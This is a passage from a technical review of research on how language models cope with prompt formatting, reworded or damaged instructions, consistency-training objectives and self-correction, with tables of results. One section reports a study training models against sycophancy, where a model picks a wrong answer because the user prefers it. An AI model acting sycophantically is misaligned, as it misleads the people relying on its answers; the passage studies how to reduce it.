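Seleznyov and colleagues studied formatting changes that few people would call noise. One format introduces the parts of an input with "Question:" and "Answer:", another puts the same words in capitals on their own lines, and a third writes them in lower case, followed by dashes. They also varied the spacing and the numbering of answer options, for instance with Roman numerals or letters in brackets.

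The study tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The 52 tasks were all classification or multiple choice and came from Natural Instructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions. The baseline was ordinary few-shot prompting. For each task, the study recorded the median accuracy over the formats and the spread, which is the gap between the best and worst accuracy.

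Two of the four methods are familiar. Template ensembles averaged the label probabilities over five formats, and LoRA fine-tuning used training samples shown in several formats. The other two adjust the model's probabilities when it answers. In an appendix, Seleznyov and colleagues also added PPCL's consistency penalty to the LoRA training.

Batch calibration assumes that a format can tilt the model towards one label on every sample. For each label y, it averages the log-probability over a batch of samples and subtracts that average from the label's log-probability on each sample x:

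score(y) = log p(y | x) − average of log p(y | xᵢ) over the batch

Suppose a model answers four yes-or-no questions, and the log-probability of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Without calibration, the model answers "yes" every time. Calibration subtracts the average lead of 1.05, leaving 0.95, 0.45, −0.55 and −0.85, so the last two answers become "no". If the format had raised the lead of "yes" equally on all four questions, the subtraction would cancel that increase. This method requires no extra model calls, but it needs the probabilities.

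Sensitivity-aware decoding penalises answers whose probability is unstable. The system replaces 15% of the input's tokens at random, several times over, and measures the variance s of each possible token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest value of

0.7 × P − 0.3 × s

where P is the token's probability on the original input. On a task with two labels, this can do very little. If "yes" and "no" share all the probability, whatever one gains the other loses, so both have the same variance and the penalty cancels out. It can change the answer only when other tokens take some of the probability.

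Batch calibration performed best, improving both accuracy and robustness. It had a smaller spread than few-shot prompting on six of the eight models, compared with four for template ensembles and one for LoRA. A conference poster by Seleznyov and colleagues reports that ensembles made models less sensitive to format but lowered accuracy, while LoRA raised accuracy without making models more robust. Adding the consistency penalty to LoRA lowered accuracy and increased the spread on every model.

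The loss of accuracy with ensembles conflicts with *Mind Your Format*, which found that ensembles of the same size raised accuracy for every model. Part of the conflict may come from the baseline, since Seleznyov and colleagues use the median over formats. A few very bad formats hardly lower a median, but they do affect an ensemble that averages probabilities. One format that gives a wrong answer high probability can outweigh several that only slightly favor the right one.

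### When the conditions change

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested the methods under class imbalance, on new combinations of familiar format elements, and across domains. For the cross-domain test, they fine-tuned on about 50,000 short-answer examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic requests, rather than on the test tasks.

Class imbalance was a serious problem for batch calibration. If the right answer to all four questions in the example were "yes", the correction would turn two right answers into wrong ones. The method in effect assumes that the labels are about equally common, which is dangerous for an operator who screens messages for rare emergencies. Seleznyov and colleagues advise using an estimate of each label's true frequency, which the operator may have from past data.

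How a model gives its answer also matters. On classification and multiple-choice tasks, the spread was larger when the model wrote its answer by greedy decoding than when the system compared the probabilities of the permitted labels. On GSM8K-Platinum, a set of math problems that require written working, the more stable decoding method varied by model, and one method could be twice as sensitive to format as another.

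Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, against 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. On single tasks, the larger models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points. Because probabilities aren't always available for commercial models, they replaced averaging with a majority vote over formats. This reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases and left accuracy about the same. The average spread fell to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

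They attribute the better result to voting, since a single bad format contributes only one vote. That is plausible, but they changed both the method and the models, and the larger models may do badly on fewer formats even without voting.

### Why the two rankings can both be right

The two studies tested almost no methods in common. Both include a method called an ensemble, but Agrawal and colleagues' ensemble votes over sampled repairs of a damaged instruction, while Seleznyov and colleagues' combines intact formats. Repair has no obvious use in the format study, because a dash in place of a colon isn't a mistake.

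Format changes and word substitutions may also do harm in different ways. A format can bias a model towards one label while leaving the task clear, and calibration is designed to remove that bias. When TextFooler replaces "sentiment" with "emotion", or "sentences" with "condemns", the prompt may no longer make the task clear, and a constant correction to the probabilities would not fix that.

Calibration might still help with some damaged instructions. A typo in the instruction affects every sample, just as the prompt format does, and if it mainly makes the model predict "positive" too often, calibration should undo part of the harm. Neither study tested this. Calibration is less likely to help with typos in the samples, since each typo affects a different sample and there is no shared bias to estimate.

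The studies also measured different things. Agrawal and colleagues compared clean instructions with the most damaging versions their search could find, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues compared formats with one another and did not use a clean version or search for damaging ones.

### Worked examples or training

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, point out that both 2025 studies cover only local changes and concentrate on methods applied when the model answers. Their own experiments test larger changes in wording and structure and compare several kinds of training with few-shot prompting, but don't include repair.

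One study trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. For three of the models, fine-tuning with a single template per dataset worked better than putting four worked examples in the prompt without fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.479 with fine-tuning and 0.192 with worked examples on ROUGE-L, a measure similar to ROUGE-1. The exception was Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.660 with worked examples and 0.634 with single-template fine-tuning, but the best training on varied templates reached 0.673. Training on varied templates also scored higher on the worst template, at up to 0.485 compared with 0.469 for worked examples.

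These models had no earlier instruction tuning, and before fine-tuning the Llama models mostly failed to give answers in the required form. Fine-tuning therefore taught them to follow an answer format, which the models most operators use can already do. The difference was small on Qwen3 8B, which is probably the better guide because its base version was by far the strongest.

### Repair and training on programming requests

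In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of repair with their own training method, NTRL-Code. They tested three code-generating models, with 1.3, 6.7 and 32 billion parameters, on three sets of programming problems, HumanEval, MBPP and LeetCode-Bench. They damaged the problem descriptions by editing characters, changing words or rewording whole passages.

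NTRL-Code uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It needs neither clean text nor correct answers.

1. The model repairs the noisy description. If the repair changes its length by more than half, the system goes back to the noisy version.
2. The model writes 64 programs from the repaired description.
3. The system groups programs that have the same structure, ignoring the names of variables, and takes one from the largest group as the target.
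4. The model writes 32 programs from the noisy description. Half of each program's score depends on its similarity to the target, and the rest on correct format and lack of repetition.
5. The system adjusts the model's parameters to favour the programs with higher scores.

After 100 such updates, the model answers noisy descriptions without a repair step. The largest group can be wrong, because the system never runs the programs to check them.

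The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over the three models and three problem sets.

| Method | Character edits | Word changes | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair guided by examples | −7.0 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Repair by a 480-billion-parameter model | +0.8 | −1.3 | −12.6 |
| Iterative self-denoising | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| NTRL-Code | +3.7 | +3.5 | +3.4 |

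Iterative self-denoising, which Yang, Nguyen and colleagues took from Agrawal and colleagues, again does best on character edits, but the benefit is small. On the other two kinds of noise, it makes results slightly worse on average. Its success on short classification instructions doesn't fully carry over to long technical descriptions.

A few large drops in score account for much of the decline in the other two rows. With character edits on MBPP, repair guided by examples cut the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 80.0% to 19.2%. Without that result, its average change under character edits would be −0.3. The large external repairer cut the smallest model's score on reworded MBPP problems from 46.6% to 0.2%. Its repairs presumably kept most of the content, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model still solved 54.0% of the repaired problems. The smallest model may have failed because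 of the layout of the repaired text.

NTRL-Code's repair step guards against such accidents by checking length. The other repairers, as Yang, Nguyen and colleagues describe them, have no such check, although it would be easy to add. NTRL-Code also had the advantage of training on the noisy test problems themselves, though without their solutions. The smallest model gained 1.1 to 1.7 points when trained on HumanEval and tested on LeetCode-Bench, compared with 1.7 to 3.9 when trained on LeetCode-Bench. Training on reworded HumanEval problems raised its score on HumanEval problems with character edits by 0.7 points, which is one more problem out of 164.

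The main results don't include scores on clean descriptions. Some of NTRL-Code's gain may therefore come from better programming in general.

Repair also contributes much of NTRL-Code's success. When Yang, Nguyen and colleagues trained the smallest model without the repair step, so that the targets came from the noisy descriptions, its average gain over the nine tests fell from 4.0 points to 1.4. Repair alone, using iterative self-denoising without any training, raised the same model's score by 0.8 points. On this model, using repair to produce the training targets therefore gave a larger gain than the two separate gains combined, which total 2.2 points.

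## Whether alignment objectives beat plain training on varied instructions

PPCL, CoIN and CoIPO each add an objective that makes a model treat equivalent prompts more alike, and their papers report better results than ordinary fine-tuning. These objectives need several versions of each prompt, and training on those versions might help even without the added objective. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested this by training the same models on the same tasks with and without PPCL's and CoIN's objectives. They found that plain training on varied templates usually did as well or better.

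### Four ways to build a batch

Training usually processes examples in batches. For each batch, the software calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss, and then adjusts all the parameters once. A developer with several templates per task must therefore decide which ones to put in the same batch.

The study compared four schemes. The table shows what each would do with batches of four, where numbers stand for examples and letters stand for templates.

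| Scheme | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single template | 1A, 2A, 3A, 4A | 5A, 6A, 7A, 8A |
| All shuffled | 3B, 7A, 1D, 3C | 8D, 2A, 5B, 6C |
| All in one batch | 1A, 1B, 1C, 1D | 2A, 2B, 2C, 2D |
| One at a time | 1A, 2A, 3A, 4A | 1B, 2B, 3B, 4B |

Sadrieh and Štefánik trained two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, and two larger ones, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used up to 10,240 examples from each of 48 datasets for training, and tested the models on 11 datasets covering other kinds of task. The templates came from PromptSource, a public collection of human-written prompts. For a question about why somebody couldn't see a cinema screen, one template includes the wording "What's the best option?" and another includes "Select the most plausible cause". None of the templates contained deliberate typos, so the results apply only to rephrasing.

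PPCL and CoIN need templates with the same expected answer, so Sadrieh and Štefánik also ran the shuffled scheme on those templates alone. This gives a fairer baseline for the two objectives.

### Results on unseen tasks

The table gives ROUGE-L scores, first averaged over all templates and then for each dataset's worst template.

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
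|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| All shuffled, same-answer templates | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.663 / 0.477 | 0.634 / 0.473 |
| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
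| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

Across the four models, single-template training averages 0.567, PPCL 0.590 and CoIN 0.589. Training on the same-answer templates, shuffled and with no added objective, averages 0.594. On this measure, varied wording accounts for the whole gain. On the worst template, the shuffled baseline averages 0.419, between PPCL at 0.409 and CoIN at 0.426.

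Using one template per batch greatly improved the small models' worst-template scores, from 0.210 to 0.363 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 on Qwen3 0.6B. Some of this gain came from longer training, because using several templates repeats each example several times. When Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the small models on a single template for five passes instead of one, the worst-template scores rose to 0.242 and 0.354. Extra steps could therefore explain about a fifth of the gain on Llama and a third on Qwen.

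Another part may come from the form of the answers. ROUGE-L scores the text a model writes, whereas a second measure in the study checks which permitted answer has the highest probability. On that measure, training with one template per batch raised the worst-template score by only 1.5 percentage points on Llama 3.2 1B and lowered it by 0.1 points on Qwen3 0.6B. Varied training may mostly have taught these models to write a usable answer when the wording was unfamiliar.

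No method came close to removing the effect of wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the gap between the best and worst templates, averaged over the models, was 57% of average performance with single-template training. With varied templates, it was 40–47%, with or without an added objective. On individual models, the gap ranged from 30% for CoIN on Llama 3.1 8B to 87% for single-template training on Llama 3.2 1B. Chance probably widens the gap a little, since one of the test datasets has 15 templates but only 56 examples.

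### The larger models

The added objectives did better on the larger models. CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3 8B, but it beat plain shuffling by only 0.005.

On Llama 3.1 8B, training on varied templates hardly changed the average score and lowered the worst-template score, from 0.519 with a single template to between 0.458 and 0.493 with the plain schemes. Only CoIN beat the single-template score, at 0.530. When the test compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, PPCL had the highest average on this model, 58.7% against 56.4% for shuffling. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that single-template training was already strong enough here to leave little room for improvement. They note that most of the progress came in the first 1,000 steps.

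These exceptions could mean that the objectives become more useful as models grow. CoIPO's results are evidence against this, since its lead over plain fine-tuning shrank with model size. The significance tests resample the test examples but not the training runs, so differences this small might change if the training were repeated.

### A second run of the comparison

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) ran a similar comparison in which every method that varied templates used only same-answer templates. Plain shuffling had the highest average on three of the four models, and using one template per batch had the highest on the fourth.

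The objectives did better on the worst template. CoIN led on Llama 3.2 1B with 0.384, against 0.369 for training with one template per batch, and PPCL led on Llama 3.1 8B with 0.563 against 0.528. But PPCL was well behind on both Qwen models. Averaged over all four models, CoIN scored 0.434 and one template per batch scored 0.432. The objectives can therefore help, but they add complexity for little or no dependable gain.

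Small changes in setup can affect results more than the choice of method does. On Qwen3 8B, shuffling the same-answer templates gave an average of 0.663 in the paper and 0.599 in the thesis, while all the paper's methods with varied templates fell within 0.020 of one another. Sadrieh suspects that leaving the model's output layer untrained affected the thesis results and advises caution with them.

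The thesis also tested whether a few well-chosen templates could replace a large set. On Qwen3 0.6B, the worst-template score rose from 0.379 with one template per dataset to 0.392 with three and 0.452 with all of them (about six per dataset on average). The rise was less steady on Llama 3.2 1B, where three templates did worse than two. Choosing a single good template was unreliable. Training Qwen3 0.6B on the templates that had scored worst in an earlier run gave a higher average score (0.541) than training it on the best-scoring ones (0.532). The two models had the same best template on only about 30% of the datasets. A developer would do better to write several templates than to search for the ideal one.

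### When templates pull in different directions

Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the differences between batch schemes to conflicting gradients. Suppose a model has only two parameters. Training on template A alone would change them by +4 and +3, and training on template B alone would change them by +4 and −2. A batch that contains both templates applies the average, +4 and +0.5, so the first parameter changes as much as it would with either template alone, but the second hardly changes.

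To see how often the templates' gradients conflict, they calculated a separate gradient for each template while training the two Llama models with all templates in one batch. At least two templates had gradients of opposite sign for 57% of the parameters in the 1B model and 64% of those trained in the 8B model. Averaging the gradients shortened them by 18 to 20%, compared with 15% in the two-parameter example.

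The conflict was strongest in the first layers. In the 8B model, the share of contested parameters was about 23 percentage points lower in the last layer than in the first. This fits the idea that the conflict comes from surface wording, which should matter less in later layers.

The percentages make the disagreement look worse than it is, because a parameter counts as contested if even one template's gradient differs in sign from the others. With six templates and random signs, 97% of the parameters would be contested. The measured gradients agreed fairly well overall, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.54.

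It is also unclear how much harm the conflict does. Using one template per batch spreads the conflict over successive steps rather than removing it. In the example, the second parameter would move by +3 and then by −2, for the same total of +1 as two steps of +0.5. Real training differs somewhat, because each step changes the gradient for the next and the optimiser adjusts the step sizes.

Sadrieh and Štefánik write that putting all templates in one batch narrows the gap between the best and worst templates mainly by lowering the best score. But on both small models, this scheme also scored highest on the worst template, slightly above using one template per batch. It might have been weak in the thesis for another reason, which is that a batch filled with versions of the same few examples varies less in other ways.

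### Why the added objectives gained so little

A training objective can fail because it doesn't change the quantity it targets, or because changing that quantity doesn't help on new tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik therefore measured the quantities that CoIN and PPCL target.

The measure for CoIN was the average cosine similarity between the hidden vectors for versions of the same example, minus the similarity between vectors for different examples. At the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, this difference was 0.74 to 0.79 after CoIN training and at most 0.063 after any other method. At the last token of the prompt, CoIN led by at most 0.03 on the Qwen models and fell behind the best plain scheme on the Llama models.

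The position matters because, in use, the model has to start answering at the end of the prompt, when it has no correct answer to encode. During training, CoIN applies its loss after the model has received the correct answer. Its matching pairs share an answer, and the pairs it pushes apart have different answers, so a model could satisfy the objective largely by encoding the answer it has just received.

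To fix this, Sadrieh applied CoIN's loss at the end of the prompt on the two small models. The difference there rose from 0.21 to 0.61 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 on Qwen3 0.6B. But the average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama and 4.4 points on Qwen, even though better separation at that position had tended to accompany higher scores across the other methods.

On Llama 3.2 1B, PPCL reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence that it penalises to 0.024 at the start of the answer on new examples from the training tasks. This was the lowest of any method, but plain shuffling alone reduced the divergence from 0.109 to 0.032, so the penalty added little. On unseen tasks, PPCL's divergence was 0.088, the highest of any method on that model.

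With plain training, this consistency didn't carry over to the unseen tasks either. On Llama 3.2 1B, every method with varied templates had a higher divergence on those tasks than the 0.070 of single-template training. Yet all of them had better worst-template scores, so more consistent probabilities are evidently a poor guide to how well a model performs on its worst template.

### How far the tuning could change the result

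The added objectives might have done better with other settings. Sadrieh and Štefánik chose a learning rate separately for every model and loss, but they tuned the weight of PPCL's penalty only on the two small models and took CoIN's settings from its original paper. They acknowledge that a full search of the settings might narrow the differences.

The risk of poor tuning seems modest for PPCL on Qwen3 0.6B. Its average score was 0.509 with a weight of 0.1 or 1 and 0.495 with a weight of 10, and fell to 0.353 only at 100. There is no such check for CoIN. Sadrieh and Štefánik argue that poor tuning can't be the whole explanation, because both objectives changed the quantities they target. But an excessive weight would also change those quantities and might harm the answers, so the changes don't show that the weights were well chosen.

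They also tested only one method of each type, and CoIPO wasn't among them. Nobody has yet compared CoIPO with plain varied training on unseen tasks under these conditions.

### Variation on single examples

The gap between the best and worst templates can greatly understate how much the template affects a model's answers. Suppose a model answers four questions with each of two templates. It gets only questions 1 and 2 right with template A, and only questions 3 and 4 right with template B. Both templates score 50%, so the gap is zero, even though the template determines whether each answer is right.

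Sadrieh therefore measures the variance of the scores that one example receives under different templates, then averages it over examples. Here each question has scores of 1 and 0, so its variance is 0.25. A model that is always wrong would have zero variance, so Sadrieh counts only examples that the model answers acceptably with at least one template.

To find how much of the variation a ranking of templates would miss, Sadrieh computes

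1 − (gap between the best and worst template averages) ÷ (average gap within single examples)

In the four-question case this is 1 − 0/1, or 100%. If template A were right on every question and template B on none, it would be 1 − 1/1, or 0%. The average over the test datasets and models was 54%, but it was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task where a few templates did badly on nearly every example.

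A high value can also come from guessing, since a model that guesses would change its answers from template to template without favouring any of them. Part of the 54% may therefore reflect tasks that were too hard. Even so, the finding suggests that choosing a better template often can't remove most of the variation. Voting over several templates is more promising, since the model often makes mistakes on different examples with different templates.

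### Merging the gradients

Sadrieh's own remedy, Prompt-TIES, changes how training combines the gradients without changing the data or the loss. It adapts TIES, a method for merging separately fine-tuned models, and starts by putting all the templates for an example in one batch.

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each template.
2. Set the smallest 20% of the entries in each gradient to zero.
3. For each parameter, add up the entries from all the templates and note the sign of the total.
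4. Average only the entries with that sign, and use the result to update the parameter.

In the two-parameter example, ignoring trimming, the entries for the second parameter are +3 and −2. Their sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES keeps +3 and discards −2. The update is then +4 for the first parameter and +3 for the second, instead of +4 and +0.5. Prompt-DARE differs only in the second step, where it sets a random 20% of the entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1.25 to keep the expected total the same.

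On the small models, which were fully fine-tuned, both methods roughly halved the example-level variance. Compared with plain training on all templates in one batch, Prompt-TIES lowered it from 0.119 to 0.067 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.111 to 0.056 on Qwen3 0.6B. The average score hardly changed. Plain shuffling was still more accurate, by 2.2 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen, and training on one template per batch gave a much better worst-template score on Llama.

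Most of this benefit disappears when the test is scored by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. With this scoring, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance only from 0.170 to 0.151 on Llama and from 0.064 to 0.063 on Qwen. Prompt-TIES may therefore make the written answers more uniform without making the model's ranking of the options much more stable.

The methods had no clear advantage on the larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. PPCL had the lowest variance on Llama 3.1 8B, and single-template training had the lowest on Qwen3 8B. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA updates for different templates don't share a common coordinate system. Choosing signs entry by entry in each of LoRA's two matrices may not give a sensible product. This is a serious limitation because many developers use LoRA to save memory. Gradient merging also needs extra memory because it stores one gradient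 per template instead of just one.

Another reason for caution is that, in large multi-task studies that Sadrieh cites, ordinary training matched specialised ways of combining gradients once the task weights were well tuned. The thesis therefore includes several strong baselines. Its merging methods may also have been at a disadvantage, because Sadrieh didn't tune their learning rate separately.

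### Aligning outputs or internal activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two kinds of alignment on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Each test prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a remark that the user prefers a particular wrong answer. The researchers trained models to respond as if the remark weren't there.

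Their output-level method first records the model's answer to the clean question, then fine-tunes the model to give that answer when the remark is present. This amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on varied prompts, with the model's own answers as labels. The activation-level method instead reduces the squared distance between the two prompts' hidden vectors at every layer, over the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

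Before training, four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the suggested wrong answer 67.0% of the time on average. Output-level training raised this to 76.9% and activation-level training to 77.3%. The activation-level method did better on three of the five models, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash it gained only 0.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the output-level method. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for training on internal states, which reduced sycophancy more than output-level training did across five open models.

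The two methods in the DeepMind study reached similar results but changed the model differently. On Gemma 3 4B, output-level training moved the hidden vectors for the two prompts further apart, and activation-level training did little to reduce the output-level loss. Irpan and colleagues had expected activation-level training either to fail or to work much better than output-level training. Their results suggest that a model can learn to ignore an irrelevant remark without processing the two prompts the same way internally.

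## Why simple self-correction competes, and where it fails

Self-denoising reduced the damage from perturbed instructions more than representation alignment did, even though it changes nothing inside the model. This seems to conflict with a well-known finding that language models are bad at correcting their own reasoning. A likely explanation is that a model has more to work with when it repairs typos, because it is reconstructing someone else's text and most of that text is usually intact. When it corrects its reasoning, it must judge a conclusion it has just reached, without any new evidence.

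### Correcting a conclusion

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The models did up to two rounds of review and revision, with no outside information about whether they were right. The table gives accuracy for the first answer, after one round, and after two.

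| Model | GSM8K | CSQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 / 75.1 / 74.7 | 75.8 / 38.1 / 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 / 91.5 / 89.0 | 82.0 / 79.5 / 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 / 88.0 / 90.0 | 84.0 / 81.5 / 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 / 43.5 / 36.5 | 64.0 / 37.5 / 36.5 |

Every score fell after review. Some of the drops amount to only a few questions, since all the models except GPT-3.5 answered just 200 per dataset. GPT-4-Turbo lost only two or three questions, but GPT-4 lost 13 on GSM8K.

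On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer after review about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. The wording of the review request also matters. The default request was to report any serious problems, which may encourage the model to find some. With a more neutral request to verify the answer, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K was 91.0%, almost the same as before the review.

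Some earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CSQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Guessing would do nearly as well, because each question has five options. Two different guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers and bring accuracy to 87.9%.

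Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and reached a similar conclusion. Models could improve an answer when they received reliable feedback, but prompting alone didn't get them to produce such feedback on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. In the Game of 24, for example, finding a way to combine four numbers to make 24 may take many attempts, but checking a solution takes a single calculation.

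The survey also warns that a weak first prompt can make self-correction look better than it is. Huang and colleagues found an example in a task that required the output to include certain words. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a better first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

Kamoi and colleagues treat the editing of human-written text, including grammatical correction, as a separate field. Their negative conclusion therefore doesn't extend to denoising.

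### Results on newer models

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested newer models on the CorrectBench benchmark, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The results varied by method. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its answer and rewrites it, raised average accuracy by 5.3 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on MATH, a harder mathematics dataset. Reflexion, without the external tools it normally relies on, lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 10.1 points. RCI, whose prompts Huang and colleagues had adapted for GSM8K and CSQA, raised accuracy by 0.5 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 3.7 on CSQA. The drop on CSQA was far smaller than GPT-3.5's in 2023, but RCI still brought little or no improvement over the first answers.

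Some of the gains may have little to do with correction. On GSM8K, asking the model to reason step by step gave 92.0%, slightly more than Self-Refine's 91.7%. The largest gain, 22.1 points for Self-Refine, was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The average there without correction was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the first answers were probably unusable, perhaps because of their format.

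Tie and colleagues also measured how often correction helps and how often it does harm. On three of the harder datasets, they applied CoVe, a method that makes the model verify parts of its answer, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fixed 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. If a is the share of first answers that are right, and these rates stay the same, the change in accuracy is

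0.408 × (1 − a) − 0.075 × a

This is positive only when a is below 84.5%. A model that starts at 70% would gain 7.0 points, while one that starts at 95% would lose 5.1. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-V3, which the paper classes as a reasoning model and which already had high scores, stayed close to its baseline on most tasks.

Newer models can therefore correct their reasoning with some methods, mainly where their first answers are often wrong. The claim that models can't do this is too strong for newer models.

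### Evidence left in the damaged text

A character edit such as "clahsify" leaves most of the letters in place, so few English words could be the original. When a word substitution turns "sentences" into "condemns", the letters don't help identify the original word, and the repairer has to rely on the rest of the instruction. If 20 words fit the context equally well, its best guess is right only 5% of the time. The repairer doesn't always need the exact word, since "texts" might work as well as "sentences", but it needs enough context to work out the task.

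If repair depends on how much evidence of the original text survives, it should work better on character edits than on word substitutions. Consistent with this, Agrawal and colleagues found that a single correction pass removed most of the damage from character edits but only a quarter of the damage from word substitutions.

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Unnatural Error Correction*, using an earlier generation of models. They scrambled the letters within words in news texts from March to August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. "Augusta National Golf Club" became "atgsuAu ntaaNloi Gflo bClu". Scrambling keeps every letter, so each scrambled word has few possible originals, and the context can usually settle whether a word was "form" or "from".

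GPT-4's repairs removed about 95% of the edit distance between the scrambled and original sentences, even when every word was completely scrambled. GPT-4 did slightly worse when only 20% of the words were scrambled, perhaps because an unnecessary change lowers this percentage more when there is less damage to undo.

Other models came fairly close to GPT-4 when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place. They did worse when only the first letter stayed, and worse still when all the letters could move. Since the sentences were the same each time, this is good evidence that the letters left in place affect how well these models repair text. But Cao and colleagues only reordered letters and didn't test inserted or replaced ones.

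GPT-4 could also use scrambled text without repairing it first. On AQUA's algebra questions, scrambling every word but leaving the numbers intact lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

### Errors in the user's text and in the model's own

Another possible explanation is that models correct a user's errors more readily than their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In the simplest case, the question was the sum 1 + 1 and the error was "The answer is 3". Tsui calls the difference in performance the blind spot:

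blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model answers correctly in 60% of cases when the error is in the user's message and 21% when it is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60 = 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models could evidently fix many of the errors they had left uncorrected.

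Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Several common fine-tuning datasets contain almost no answers in which a mistake is corrected partway through. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models, which are trained on many such examples, had little or no blind spot.

Self-denoising avoids the blind spot because the damaged text is in the prompt, as is each earlier repair when the method is applied iteratively. This may contribute to its success but can't fully explain it, since models repair character edits much better than word substitutions even though both are in the prompt. A blind spot should also make models change their answers too rarely, but the models that Huang and colleagues tested often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

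Wrong conclusions also seem hard to detect even when they appear to come from someone else. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognise some of the rest.

### Why repairing first helps

In experiments, models often answer better when they first repair a damaged text, but the reasons are still conjecture. The clues that survive in the text explain why repair is possible, but not why it helps to do it before answering. The repaired text contains nothing that the same model couldn't have worked out from the damaged one, so a perfect reader would gain nothing from the extra step.

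Self-correction may help because repaired words split into familiar tokens, which are easier for the model to use when it answers. The model may also do better when it handles one task at a time. Mu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo supports the second explanation, since accuracy usually fell when the model had to correct and answer a question in a single call.

It is also unclear how models learn to repair text. Cao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned from a large amount of text with errors, or from training tasks that involved restoring damaged text. They also suggest the ability may simply emerge as models grow. They couldn't test these ideas because they had no access to the model's internals or training details.

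### Grammar, speech and scanning errors

*Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024) tested how well models correct sentences with real mistakes, many made by people learning English. On the JFLEG dataset, GPT-4 scored 64.9 without any training for the task, just above the 64.7 of the best earlier system in the comparison. On BEA-19, it scored 59.6, well below the 75.9 of systems trained for the task. Llama 3 scored only 51.9 on JFLEG and 35.2 on BEA-19.

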